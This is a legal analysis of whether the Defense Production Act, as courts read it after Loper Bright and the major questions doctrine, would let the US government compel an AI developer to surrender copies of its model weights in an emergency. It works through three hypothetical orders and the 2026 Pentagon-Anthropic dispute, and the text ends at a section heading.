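# How the Major Questions Doctrine and Loper Bright Would Affect an Emergency Government Demand for AI Model Weights

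## What a government demand for model weights would look like

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. No federal statute expressly lets the government take a copy of them from a private developer. An administration that wanted a copy in an emergency would have to rely on an older law, most likely the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the President direct private industry for the national defense. Congress wrote the DPA during the Korean War with factories in mind. Courts would have to decide whether it covers a file on an AI company's servers, and the Supreme Court has recently changed how they decide such questions.

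Two Supreme Court rulings matter most. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court applied what it called the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to show clear authorization from Congress when it claims a power of vast economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended Chevron deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Both rulings make it harder for officials to claim a new power under an old law. But neither settles whether the government could demand model weights, because Congress expressly gave the President powers of compulsion in the Defense Production Act (DPA), and did so in broad language.

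### Weights, and what a copy gives its holder

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them using other numbers called weights, layer after layer, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's computers adjust them repeatedly until the predictions are good, so the weights are the product of most of what the company spent on chips, electricity, data and staff. The weights are stored as files. A trillion weights, at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

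Customers of the leading closed models normally buy access and do not receive the model weights. They send requests to computers that the developer or its cloud partner runs, and those computers return answers. The developer can screen requests, suspend an account, replace the model or switch it off. In June 2026 the government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it would disable both for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. Anthropic could not have disabled copies stored on its customers' own machines.

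Anyone with a copy of the weights, the code to run them and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. This changes the weights and so the model's behavior, including which requests it refuses. The military cares about refusals. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, described records from a freedom-of-information lawsuit showing that the Pentagon sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon had to ask the vendor for this, but if it held the weights, its own engineers could try to reduce refusals themselves.

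Whoever holds a copy of the weights can copy them again, which makes them different from nearly everything else the government has commandeered. If a court orders officials to return a ship, anyone can check whether they have done so, but returning a drive does not show that officials kept no other copies. Inspectors can check the machines they know about, but they cannot rule out copies elsewhere, and a developer's inspectors are unlikely to get access to a classified network at all.

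A developer can install a model on a customer's secure network but use encryption and contract terms to keep the customer from accessing the weights. So an agency that already uses a model on classified computers does not necessarily have access to the model's weights.

### The example order

Suppose a foreign cyberattack has knocked out part of the US power grid. An official with DPA power delegated by the President signs an order to an American AI developer. The official finds that the developer's strongest model is necessary for the national defense, cites the DPA, leaves payment to be settled later and gives the company 72 hours to comply. This example order comes in three versions.

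In Version A, the government demands priority access to the existing service. The developer must answer the government's requests ahead of everyone else's, and the weights stay where they are. If a court later finds the order unlawful, the developer restores the old queue and tallies its losses. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls this "queue-jumping" and considers the authority for it well established because agencies regularly use that authority in defense procurement, including for software.

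Version B demands a complete copy of the weights and the code to run them. The developer keeps its own copy and can continue selling access, but it loses exclusive control. It can no longer enforce its usage limits by refusing service, and there is a second place from which the weights could be stolen. The government still has serious reasons to want this version. In a grid emergency, the link to a company's data center may fail, and commanders may not want to depend on a system that the vendor could cut off if it changed its mind.

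Version C demands a copy and requires the developer to give up its own. The developer loses the product and whatever part of its business depends on it. An official might defend this by arguing that the model is too dangerous to leave in private hands, or that the developer cannot protect it from foreign spies. Here the government has the verification problem, because it cannot be sure that the developer has deleted every copy. An official who wanted certainty would soon ask to search servers and backups as well.

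Many people would call Version C nationalization, and some would also use the term for Version B. The Cairo Review article *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warned that the term can obscure as much as it clarifies. That is true here because the three versions take quite different things from the company, and a court could well uphold one while blocking another.

### Who can issue such an order, and who can stop it

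A President's power to command a private company must come from the Constitution or a statute. The Defense Production Act (DPA) is one such statute. Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* quotes former Senator Phil Gramm, who called it "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". Congress gave the Act's powers to "the President", who delegates them to department heads by executive order. Schadlow counts seven departments and two agencies that may use these powers if the President authorizes it. Department heads then write regulations and assign the daily work to officials below them.

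A challenger can attack any link in this chain by arguing that Congress never granted the power, that the President never delegated it to this department, or that the official exceeded the delegation. The major questions doctrine and *Loper Bright* bear on the first argument. Timing also matters, because the DPA is a temporary law that Congress has extended many times. When Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, the latest extension ran through September 2026. The example order assumes that the Act's powers are in force.

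The company would usually sue in a federal district court, before a single judge. That judge can block the demand for some days with a temporary restraining order (TRO), and then until the end of the case with a preliminary injunction. The losing side can go to a court of appeals, normally before three judges, and then ask the Supreme Court to step in. For some kinds of government action, Congress has sent challengers straight to an appeals court. A case that goes through all three levels in the ordinary way takes years. Emergency requests go through the same courts much faster, and any of these courts can grant a stay, which suspends a government action or a lower court's ruling during review.

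The 72-hour deadline keeps running in the meantime, and refusing is dangerous because the DPA carries criminal penalties. Rozenshtein, following the legal analyst Charlie Bullock, expects a company in this position to comply under protest and seek a TRO at once. That is sensible for Version A, but under Version B complying would mean handing over what the lawsuit is meant to protect, so the company would need its TRO before the deadline.

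### The threat of February 2026

All of this was mostly hypothetical until early 2026. In July 2025, Anthropic became the first frontier AI company with permission to deploy its models on classified US government networks. According to Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, the Pentagon at first accepted restrictions on using Anthropic's model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. But in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, and Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions.

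On Tuesday, 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and set a deadline of Friday evening. Axios, in *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, reported that the Pentagon threatened either to cut ties and declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to invoke the DPA and force the company to tailor its model to the military's needs. The "supply chain risk" declaration would make other military contractors certify that they do not use Claude in their Pentagon work. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) describes the second threat as invoking the DPA to keep using the software even if Anthropic did not agree.

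The two threats are hard to reconcile because one treats the company as a danger to military supply and the other treats its product as something the military cannot do without. One official acknowledged that need, telling Axios, "We need them and we need them now," at a time when Claude was the only model in the military's classified systems.

Anthropic did not comply. On Friday night President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using its tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and by June they were litigating the designation, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Because the Pentagon used the designation instead of carrying out the DPA threat, no court had to rule on the threat.

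The dispute concerned the terms on which the military could use Claude and, possibly, retraining, rather than access to the weights. Rozenshtein writes that the government might have demanded the same model without the contractual limits, or it might have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove safeguards from the model itself. He thinks the first demand is easier to defend because the second looks much more like an order to make a new product. A demand for a copy of the weights fits neither description well. The weights already exist, so nobody has to build anything, but a closed developer does not offer them for sale.

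The reaction at the time shows how an actual order would be received. Some experts told the Associated Press that using the Act in this way would be unprecedented (*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*). Senators Warren and Kim warned that turning it on American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it (*Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*). Losing that consensus would hurt the government, which must keep asking Congress to renew the Act.

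### Whether anyone has asked for weights since

There is no known public report of an official demand for the weights themselves. The closest precedent is President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded. It used the information-gathering title of the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, but it did not require them to hand over the weights.

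Since February, the Trump administration has asked for access and assurance. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order doesn't define "access" or mention weights, and it rules out reading the framework section as authority for mandatory licensing. In August, the National Security Agency's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models under the voluntary testing program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

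The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, comes closer to the reasoning behind Version B. It directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system on which the military depends. It does not mention weights either, and it directs agencies to act within existing law, so it adds no power to compel anyone. Still, a lawyer defending Version B would surely cite it, because holding its own copy of the weights is about the most reliable way for the government to meet that goal.

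Some of the relevant documents are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether "access" ever means a copy of the weights, and the public record offers developers limited reassurance. The memorandum calls for a classified annex. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the testing framework, and it was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*.

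The administration publicly emphasizes cooperation with AI companies. When the White House announced a further executive order and an industry accord in September, the vice president stressed working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The Pentagon has also reduced its dependence on any one supplier. It was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A developer facing the example order would cite that move as evidence that the government can manage without any single company's model.

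But officials have kept the option of coercion. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who sat in on the February meeting, said in October that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports his account that Anthropic refused in June to pull back a model whose safeguards users could bypass, and that the company was under export controls within two hours.

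Two hours is far less than the 72 hours in the example order, and less than most courts need to schedule a hearing. The developer therefore faces two separate questions: whether an old statute authorizes the order and, if it does not, whether a court can stop the order before the copy leaves the building.

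## Whether model weights fit the words of the Defense Production Act

Section 101(a) of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (50 U.S.C. § 4511(a)) gives the President the two powers that matter most here. The priorities power lets him require a company to perform orders that "he deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" ahead of all its other orders. To assure that priority, he can also require the company to accept such an order, after finding it capable of performing. The allocations power lets him distribute "materials, services, and facilities" in any manner, "upon such conditions, and to such extent as he shall deem necessary".

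The company would have little basis for arguing that the emergency falls outside the Act. Congress defined "national defense" to include homeland security and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", which clearly covers restoring a power grid that foreign attackers have knocked out. The word "deems" also leaves the judgment of need largely to the President, so showing that a rival's model could do the same work would not help the company much. The main dispute would be over what the President may demand, and courts now decide for themselves what an old statute means.

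### The priorities power

Version A, priority access, fits this power easily because the developer already sells answers from its model to other customers. The Commerce Department runs the system for most industrial goods, under a regulation that CustomsMobile (2025) reproduces. An official places a "rated order", which is rated either DO or DX. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated orders. The order needs a delivery date ("immediately" does not count), a signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the rules.

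The supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order, and 10 for a DX order. In an emergency, the official can shorten that period, to as little as six hours if the hazard has already occurred. So the 72-hour deadline in the example order is not a defect in itself, as long as the order includes the regulation's emergency wording.

Version B, the delivered copy, is harder to fit within the Act's words. Congress allowed the President to compel acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority". If nobody else has ordered a copy of the weights, the company can argue that there is no priority to assure. The government would answer that its order takes priority over "any other contract or order", of whatever kind, and that the staff who prepare the copy would otherwise be serving other customers. This answer is weak because copying a file takes very little of a company's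 capacity.

The government has a stronger argument on the word "capable". The power reaches any company the President finds able to do the work, even if the company doesn't normally do it, and any developer can copy its own files. But Congress excluded "contracts of employment", so the government could order the company to provide technical support for the government's copy but could not use this power to force the company's engineers into government jobs.

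### Finding a word for the weights

The allocations power covers materials, services and facilities, which Congress defined in section 702 (50 U.S.C. § 4552). "Materials" includes raw materials, commodities, articles, components, products and "items of supply". The government would call the weights a product or an article. The company could reply that the list covers things suppliers ship, and that a file it keeps on its own systems is not an item of supply.

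The company should not rely too heavily on the argument that weights are intangible. The Act's definition of "materials" uses the word "includes" before its list of items, which leaves room for others, and agencies already place priority orders for software. A judge who accepts software as a material is unlikely to exclude weights merely because they are intangible. The company's more serious objection is that it has never offered the weights to anyone.

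The second part of the definition of materials covers "technical information or services ancillary to the use of" the goods in the first part. Weights are certainly technical information, but ancillary information supports the use of something else, as a repair manual supports the use of a machine, and here the weights are the thing being used. A government lawyer might argue that "ancillary" describes only the services, though the phrase reads more naturally if it describes both. This part of the definition is more useful for the rest of Version B, because if the weights are a product, the code and documentation needed to run them are ancillary to its use.

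"Services" means any effort "needed for or incidental to" a long list of activities, ending with "other national defense programs and activities". Answering the government's requests is plainly a service, so Version A fits here as well. The government could argue that exporting and delivering the weights, as Version B requires, is also a service, but that reading is too broad. Delivering any object takes effort, so every demand for an object would become a demand for a service, and Congress would not have needed the word "materials".

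The President could also designate frontier AI a "critical technology", which the Act defines to include any technology the President designates as essential to the national defense. A "critical technology item" is a material that employs, uses or derives from that technology. A designation would not make it easier to demand the weights, because an item must already be a material to qualify, and section 101(a) does not list critical technology items among the things the President can allocate. It would, however, strengthen a demand for engineering help, because the definition of services covers effort needed for the "development" or "use" of such an item. Rozenshtein points out that the government could rely on "development" to defend an order to retrain a model.

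The Act defines "facilities" as buildings and other improvements to land, along with services relating to their use. That definition includes data centers but not model weights. An official who doubted that the Act covered the weights could instead reserve part of the data center that runs them. This would be a stronger form of Version A, but it would not help commanders whose link to that data center had failed.

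### Taking a product off the civilian market

If the weights count as a material, section 101(b) bars the President from using these powers to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" without making two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without disrupting normal distribution significantly enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

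This limit hardly applies to Version A, which concerns a service. It should not block Version B either, because the developer keeps its own copy and continues to sell access. Version C, sole government custody, is different because it ends civilian distribution of the model.

For Version C, the government could argue that controlling one company's model does not control the "general distribution" of any material, since customers can turn to rival models. But that argument is hard to reconcile with its claim that this particular model is necessary for the national defense. If the government makes the two findings instead, the company will ask why a second copy would not meet the need, since a copy would give the government all it requires for its own use without disrupting the civilian market. The remaining reason for Version C is to keep the model away from everyone else, but section 101(b)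 refers to the government's requirements "for such material", which suggests that the provision addresses shortages rather than dangerous materials.

If Commerce were handling the matter, the official in the example order could not make these findings alone. Rules in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Allocation Actions*, 2026) require the Secretary of Commerce or a designee to make a written finding and send it through two White House advisers for the President's approval.

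### The government's reading: an existing item on new conditions

Rozenshtein's distinction between existing and new products gives the government a good case for Version B, because the model is already trained. He compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge refused, finding that the government wanted an authority "that Congress chose not to confer". Copying weights would take less new work than the FBI wanted from Apple. The government also has a stronger statute here, because the DPA expressly grants a power to compel, while the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in courts' powers.

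The government's lawyers would then rely on the phrase "upon such conditions". They would argue that the model is a service the developer already provides, and that the computers it runs on are a condition of the allocation. On this view, the government is requiring the same service and only changing where it runs.

Rozenshtein sets out a similar argument for a demand that Anthropic supply Claude without its contractual limits on use. Charlie Bullock observed that neither side's argument there was "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government. That view applies only partly to Version B, which gives the government the means to produce the service itself. Dropping a contract term leaves the model on the vendor's computers, where the vendor can still switch it off.

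The government can also point to how officials and courts have read the Act. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein cites, notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security take the broad view that the government can make companies accept orders for products they do not ordinarily make.

In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an early appeals court ruling, the Fifth Circuit also read the Act broadly. An airline had sued over jets delivered late during the Vietnam War, and the manufacturer blamed military work, some of which officials had prioritized through informal pressure rather than formal orders. The court held that the Act could cover such informal demands. The ruling helps the government defend how it uses its powers, but is much less help on what it may demand, because the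 case concerned late aircraft, not an order for something the manufacturer had never sold.

The company's best reply on the text is that conditions govern how the President allocates something and do not expand what he can allocate. The word "allocate" also fits copying weights poorly. Rozenshtein describes how officials used the power in the Korean War to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production, and in the coronavirus pandemic to redirect medical supplies. Copper sent to the military was unavailable to anyone else. Copying the weights does not reduce a shared supply, so the government would be acquiring something rather than dividing a supply. Baker says officials have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and describes its broad wording as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

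Commerce's rules make the allocation route even harder. Officials may use it only when the priorities power cannot produce enough supply, or when using that power would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. They must first write a plan that sets out the shortage, the sources of supply and the effect on civilians. They must spread allocation orders equitably among suppliers and may not make anyone give up "a disproportionate share of the civilian market". An order to a single developer is hard to reconcile with equitable distribution, and Version C would take that developer's whole market for the model.

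An allocation order also needs a Commerce official's signature and specific start and end dates. An end date makes sense for reserved computing time, but for a copy of the weights it would presumably mean deleting the copy on that date, and the developer could not verify the deletion.

An allocation order is much harder to refuse than an order under the priorities rules. The allocation rules require a supplier to "accept and comply with every allocation order", with no exception for items the supplier does not sell. The priorities rules have that exception, and the company would rely on it heavily.

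### The company's reading: a product it has never sold

Under section 700.13(c) of the Commerce regulation, a supplier may reject a rated order "for an item not supplied or for a service not performed". It may also reject an order for an item that it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in two years. This second ground closely fits a closed developer's weights, because the company produces them, runs them on computers it controls, and sells only their output. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2019), the Commerce office that administers the system, had already published both grounds in the same words.

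The Commerce rule's wording also favors suppliers more than other departments' rules do. The Agriculture Department's version, also in the eCFR, lets a supplier refuse a service "not capable of being performed", while the Commerce rule lets a supplier refuse a service it does not perform, even if it could.

The developer's past dealings could weaken this defense. A supplier that has sold some of an own-use item must accept rated orders up to the quantity it sold in the past two years. The government needs only one copy of the weights, so a single earlier sale could be enough. Government lawyers would look closely at the developer's contracts with cloud partners and classified customers. The developer would say that those partners only host the model and never bought the weights. The developer would also lose the right to refuse if it discriminated among customers, so it could not easily license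 the weights to a bank and then refuse to supply them to the Pentagon.

But the regulation has a much bigger gap, because every ground for refusal applies "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". If the example order came from another department, the company could reject it, but Commerce could then issue a directive that removed its ground for refusal. Congress also allowed agencies to issue temporary DPA regulations without the usual 30 days of public comment when an official finds urgent and compelling circumstances. So the rule protects the company against a hasty or badly drafted order, but not against a determined administration that follows the required procedures.

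The remaining argument is that a directive cannot give Commerce a power that Congress withheld, and Baker's view matters most here. He thinks that if Congress meant to make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily supply, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law", and he finds no such statement. The government can reply that "capable of their performance" is reasonably clear, because a factory that can make ventilators is capable of it even if it has never made them before.

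A company could also object that the example order sets no price. A supplier may reject a rated order from a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and the example order leaves payment for later. In Version A, the official can fix this by paying the published rate. In Version B, there is no published rate because the developer has never sold the weights. The missing price will not decide the case, but it supports the company's argument that the priorities system is designed for an existing market, where the seller has usual terms and there are other buyers to compare with.

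### The requisition power that Congress ended

The company can also argue from history. The opening lines of the 1950 Act describe it as a law to set up priorities and allocations for materials and facilities, and to "authorize the requisitioning thereof". To requisition property is to take it for public use and pay the owner. Congress gave that power its own title, Title II, and added an authority to condemn property in July 1951. It let the whole title expire on 30 June 1953 and repealed what was left in 2009.

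So the same Congress gave the President one power to allocate materials and a different power to requisition them. If the power to allocate materials had already included the power to take them, Title II would have been unnecessary. But if Title II was necessary, then in 1953 the President lost the power to take materials. This argument is especially strong against Version C, which is a requisition because the government takes the product and leaves the owner with a claim for money.

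This argument is weaker against Version B. The government would argue that companies have delivered goods under compulsory priority orders since 1953, and that a rated order for radar sets isn't called a requisition. The developer would also be paid and keep its own copy. The company would answer that it loses exclusive control, which is most of what makes the weights valuable, and that an order with no agreed price looks more like a taking than a sale. Both sides' points are fair. On the Act's words alone, Version A is secure, Version C probably fails, and Version B could go either way. The company is slightly ahead on Version B because the government needs a generous reading at more than one step.

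### Weights as "information"

The government could also invoke section 705, which doesn't depend on the word "materials". It entitles the President to obtain information from any person, require reports, and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property", by subpoena or otherwise. A government lawyer might argue that weights are literally information, and that the company keeps them in its records. The section also allows a person who does not want to send original records elsewhere to give the government "a true copy", certified under oath.

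But Congress limited this power to information that is necessary or appropriate to the "enforcement or the administration of this Act", which includes studies of what American industry can do for the national defense. Running a model to defend the grid is neither enforcement nor administration. The true-copy rule also shows that Congress had in mind documents whose contents can be stated, because it lets a person agree with the government on "the information contained in" the documents instead of providing a copy. That is possible for a production schedule, but nobody could replace a trillion weights with an agreed statement of what they contain, and such a statement would be useless to a government that wants to run the model.

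Section 705 gives the government a better argument if it wants to study the model. An agency could claim that it cannot assess the country's AI capacity without testing the strongest systems, and that serious testing requires the weights. But the company could offer supervised tests on its own machines, and the right to inspect property suggests examining the weights where they are kept. Regulations under the section must also ensure that officials define the scope and purpose of an inquiry beforehand and check that no other agency already has adequate data. If officials obtained a copy for a study and then used it in military operations, that use would be well outside the purpose that justified obtaining it.

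The reporting duties in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 rested on section 705 of the DPA, and Rozenshtein writes that Republicans attacked them as "overreach". The textual objection is that section 705 serves the administration of the DPA, while a standing duty to report safety tests looks more like regulation of a new industry. The government could answer that the section expressly covers studies of industrial capability. Rozenshtein thinks the order's use of the DPA makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act does not reach AI at all. But the developer could reply that even then officials did not claim that "information" meant the model itself.

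### The expiry date and the bill in Congress

Most of the Act's powers were due to lapse on 30 September but now expire on 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) made that change in a draft of the stopgap funding bill, and *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reported that the stopgap became law on 2 September. By the end of November, Congress had not agreed on what would follow. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that another stopgap was widely expected, with the administration suggesting an end date of 31 March and some Democrats preferring February. Another stopgap would extend the Act's powers only if Congress included a provision to do so.

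Four provisions of the Act have no expiry date, but none of them would support a demand for weights. Section 104 bars wage and price controls unless Congress authorizes them by joint resolution, and it restricts work on chemical and biological weapons. Section 707 shields companies from liability for complying with an order that a court later finds invalid. Section 708 covers voluntary agreements among companies, and section 721 covers foreign takeovers.

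If the Act lapsed, the government would still have some arguments. Congress provided that the Act's end does not affect contracts already made under it, so a developer that accepted an order on 10 December could not drop it on the 12th just because the Act had lapsed. Under the text of section 705, the government's power to obtain information lasts for two years after the Act ends, although the general expiry clause does not list that power among its exceptions.

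In a grid emergency, officials might turn to section 101(c), which covers materials, equipment and services needed "to maximize domestic energy supplies". Congress provided in 1975 that this power, as it then stood, would survive the expiration of the rest of the Act. The current version requires findings that the items are scarce, critical and essential to certain energy purposes, such as maintaining energy facilities, and that the government cannot reasonably achieve those purposes without using the power. A model that helps engineers restore a damaged grid might meet those requirements, but the government would still have to show that the model's weights are materials, equipment or services.

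The proposed long-term replacement, H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 on 15 April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

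The bill would make several changes to Title I that bear on the example order. It would delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the President would have to deem an order necessary. That would make little difference here, because the official has already found the model necessary. The bill would also add conditions to section 101(b). The President could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Such control could last one year, with an extension of up to 180 days if the President reports to Congress that it is essential.

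The Congressional Research Service describes the emergency requirement as a condition for invoking Title I at all. The bill's wording is narrower, because it makes the requirement part of the limit on controlling the civilian market. The requirement would therefore not apply to Versions A and B in most cases, though it probably would to Version C. A President could easily declare an emergency over a grid attack, but the one-year limit would rule out permanent sole custody.

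The bill would also allow agencies to "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies under the priorities and allocations powers. An agency could then try to waive the rule that lets a developer refuse to supply what it has never sold.

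## Who decides what an old statute means after Loper Bright

Whether the government can demand a delivered copy of the weights (Version B) depends on statutory words that a careful lawyer could read either way. Until *Loper Bright* ended Chevron deference in June 2024, a federal agency could win such a dispute without having the better argument. Courts still respect choices that Congress explicitly gave to the executive, and they hesitate to second-guess officials about the facts of a security threat. People easily confuse these forms of deference with Chevron, but the example order relies on them much more than on Chevron.

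### From Chevron to the herring boats

In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court set out a two-step test for reviewing an agency's reading of a statute. A judge first asked whether Congress had "directly spoken to the precise question at issue". If it had, the judge applied what Congress had decided, regardless of the agency's view. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was "permissible", even if the judge would have read the law differently. Courts cited *Chevron* more than 18,000 times in forty years, according to Craig's *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2025).

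The U.S. Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about small businesses that fish for Atlantic herring. Federal law allows fishery managers to put observers on boats to collect data. Congress had expressly made three groups of vessels pay for their observers, and the herring boats were not among them. The National Marine Fisheries Service made them pay anyway, at up to $710 a day, and estimated that this could cut a boat's annual returns by as much as 20 percent. Two appeals courts upheld the rule by deferring to the agency.

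The fishermen argued, much as the company does about requisitioning, that because Congress granted a power in one place, its silence elsewhere should count against the government. Under Chevron, an agency could defeat that argument just by persuading a judge that the statute was unclear.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, based the decision on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that companies use for most challenges to federal agencies. Section 706 directs the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". It tells courts to defer to agencies' policy choices and findings of fact, but not to their answers on questions of law. Judges must therefore find the best reading of a statute themselves, and Roberts wrote of any proposed reading that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible". He added that when the dispute is about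 the scope of an agency's own power, "abdication in favor of the agency is least appropriate". The Court did not decide whether the herring rule was lawful, and sent both cases back to the lower courts.

So a judge would decide whether weights are "materials" under the DPA, and the official's view would not decide between two plausible readings. The company would also quote the Court's statement that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it, since nobody in 1950 was thinking of a file of learned numbers. That would help the company only a little, because in the 2018 case it was quoting, *Wisconsin Central v. United States*, the Court also accepted that old words can apply to new things.

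The government might argue that whether a file is a "material" is a question of fact, much like the one in *Gray v. Powell* (1941). There the Court let an agency decide whether a railroad with its own coal arrangements was a coal "producer", because Congress had specifically given the agency that decision. But Congress itself defined "materials" in the DPA, while letting the President designate critical technologies, which suggests that it did not mean to give him control over the definition of materials.

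### What the government's past readings are worth

*Loper Bright* preserved an older and weaker form of respect, named after *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). Under *Skidmore*, a judge may use an agency's reading as guidance, but the agency has only the "power to persuade". The reading's weight depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. Readings that date from around the time the statute was passed and have not changed since carry the most weight.

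This was true even during the Second World War. The Supreme Court recalled a 1944 case in which it had declined to follow the Price Administrator's view on whether a warehouse counted as an exempt public utility, because that view had not yet become settled practice.

Skidmore helps the government on Version A (priority access) because agencies have long placed priority orders, including for software. The government can support Version B by citing its emergency officials' broad view of the Act, while the company can cite the Commerce rule on items a supplier does not sell. A new directive to hand over weights would be a change of position, and an official with three days to act is unlikely to produce the thorough reasoning that courts give weight to under Skidmore. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion on the DPA is also too recent to count as a long-held view.

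*Loper Bright* may even help the government here. Under the Chenery principle, courts normally judge an agency's action only on the reasons the agency gave at the time. Judge Henderson of the D.C. Circuit has suggested that after *Loper Bright* this rule may no longer apply to pure questions of statutory meaning, as Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026) points out. If a judge has to find the best reading anyway, it shouldn't matter whether the agency relied on that reading. An official could then sign a poorly argued order, and government lawyers could defend it in court with a better reading of the DPA.

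### Choices that Congress left to the President

Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress wanted the executive to choose. *Loper Bright* recognized that Congress can do this by letting an agency define a term or fill in the details of a scheme, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) separates this discretion from *Chevron* deference, under which courts treated any ambiguity as a grant of discretion. Courts still review such choices leniently and may now find express delegations more readily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024).

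The DPA's priorities power fits this description closely, because it covers orders the President deems "necessary or appropriate", and "appropriate" is one of the Court's examples. A judge who doubted that the military needed this model would have little room to rule against the government on that ground.

The government could even argue that a judge cannot review the finding of necessity at all. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had fired an employee under a law that let its director dismiss staff whenever he "shall deem such termination necessary or advisable". The Supreme Court held that this wording gave judges no standard for reviewing the dismissal under the APA, although the employee could still bring constitutional claims. The allocations power uses very similar words, "as he shall deem necessary". The company would reply that dismissing one's own staff is quite different from commanding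 a private business, and that Congress supplied a standard by defining "national defense".

Winning that argument would not settle Version B for the government, because the court would still have to fix the boundaries of the delegation. In the allocations power, "deem necessary" governs the conditions and extent of an allocation, but not the list of things the President may allocate, which is "materials, services, and facilities". The priorities power is better for the government because it lets the President choose the orders themselves. But he can compel a company to accept an order only "for the purpose of assuring such priority", and a judge would decide what that phrase means.

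This boundary mattered in the dispute over tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) explicitly grants the President wide discretion, and Just Security's *Foreign Affairs Deference After Chevron* cited it as an example of such a law soon after *Loper Bright*. But in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court decided for itself whether that discretion included tariffs, and ruled that it did not.

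An agency must still reason properly within the boundaries of its authority. When *Loper Bright* discussed flexible words, it quoted *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), which the agency lost because it had decided that regulating power plants was "appropriate and necessary" without considering the cost. The official in the example order could make a similar mistake by demanding a copy without considering whether priority access would be enough. For Version C, sole government custody, the official would also have to explain why the developer cannot keep a copy.

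### Facts and predictions about security

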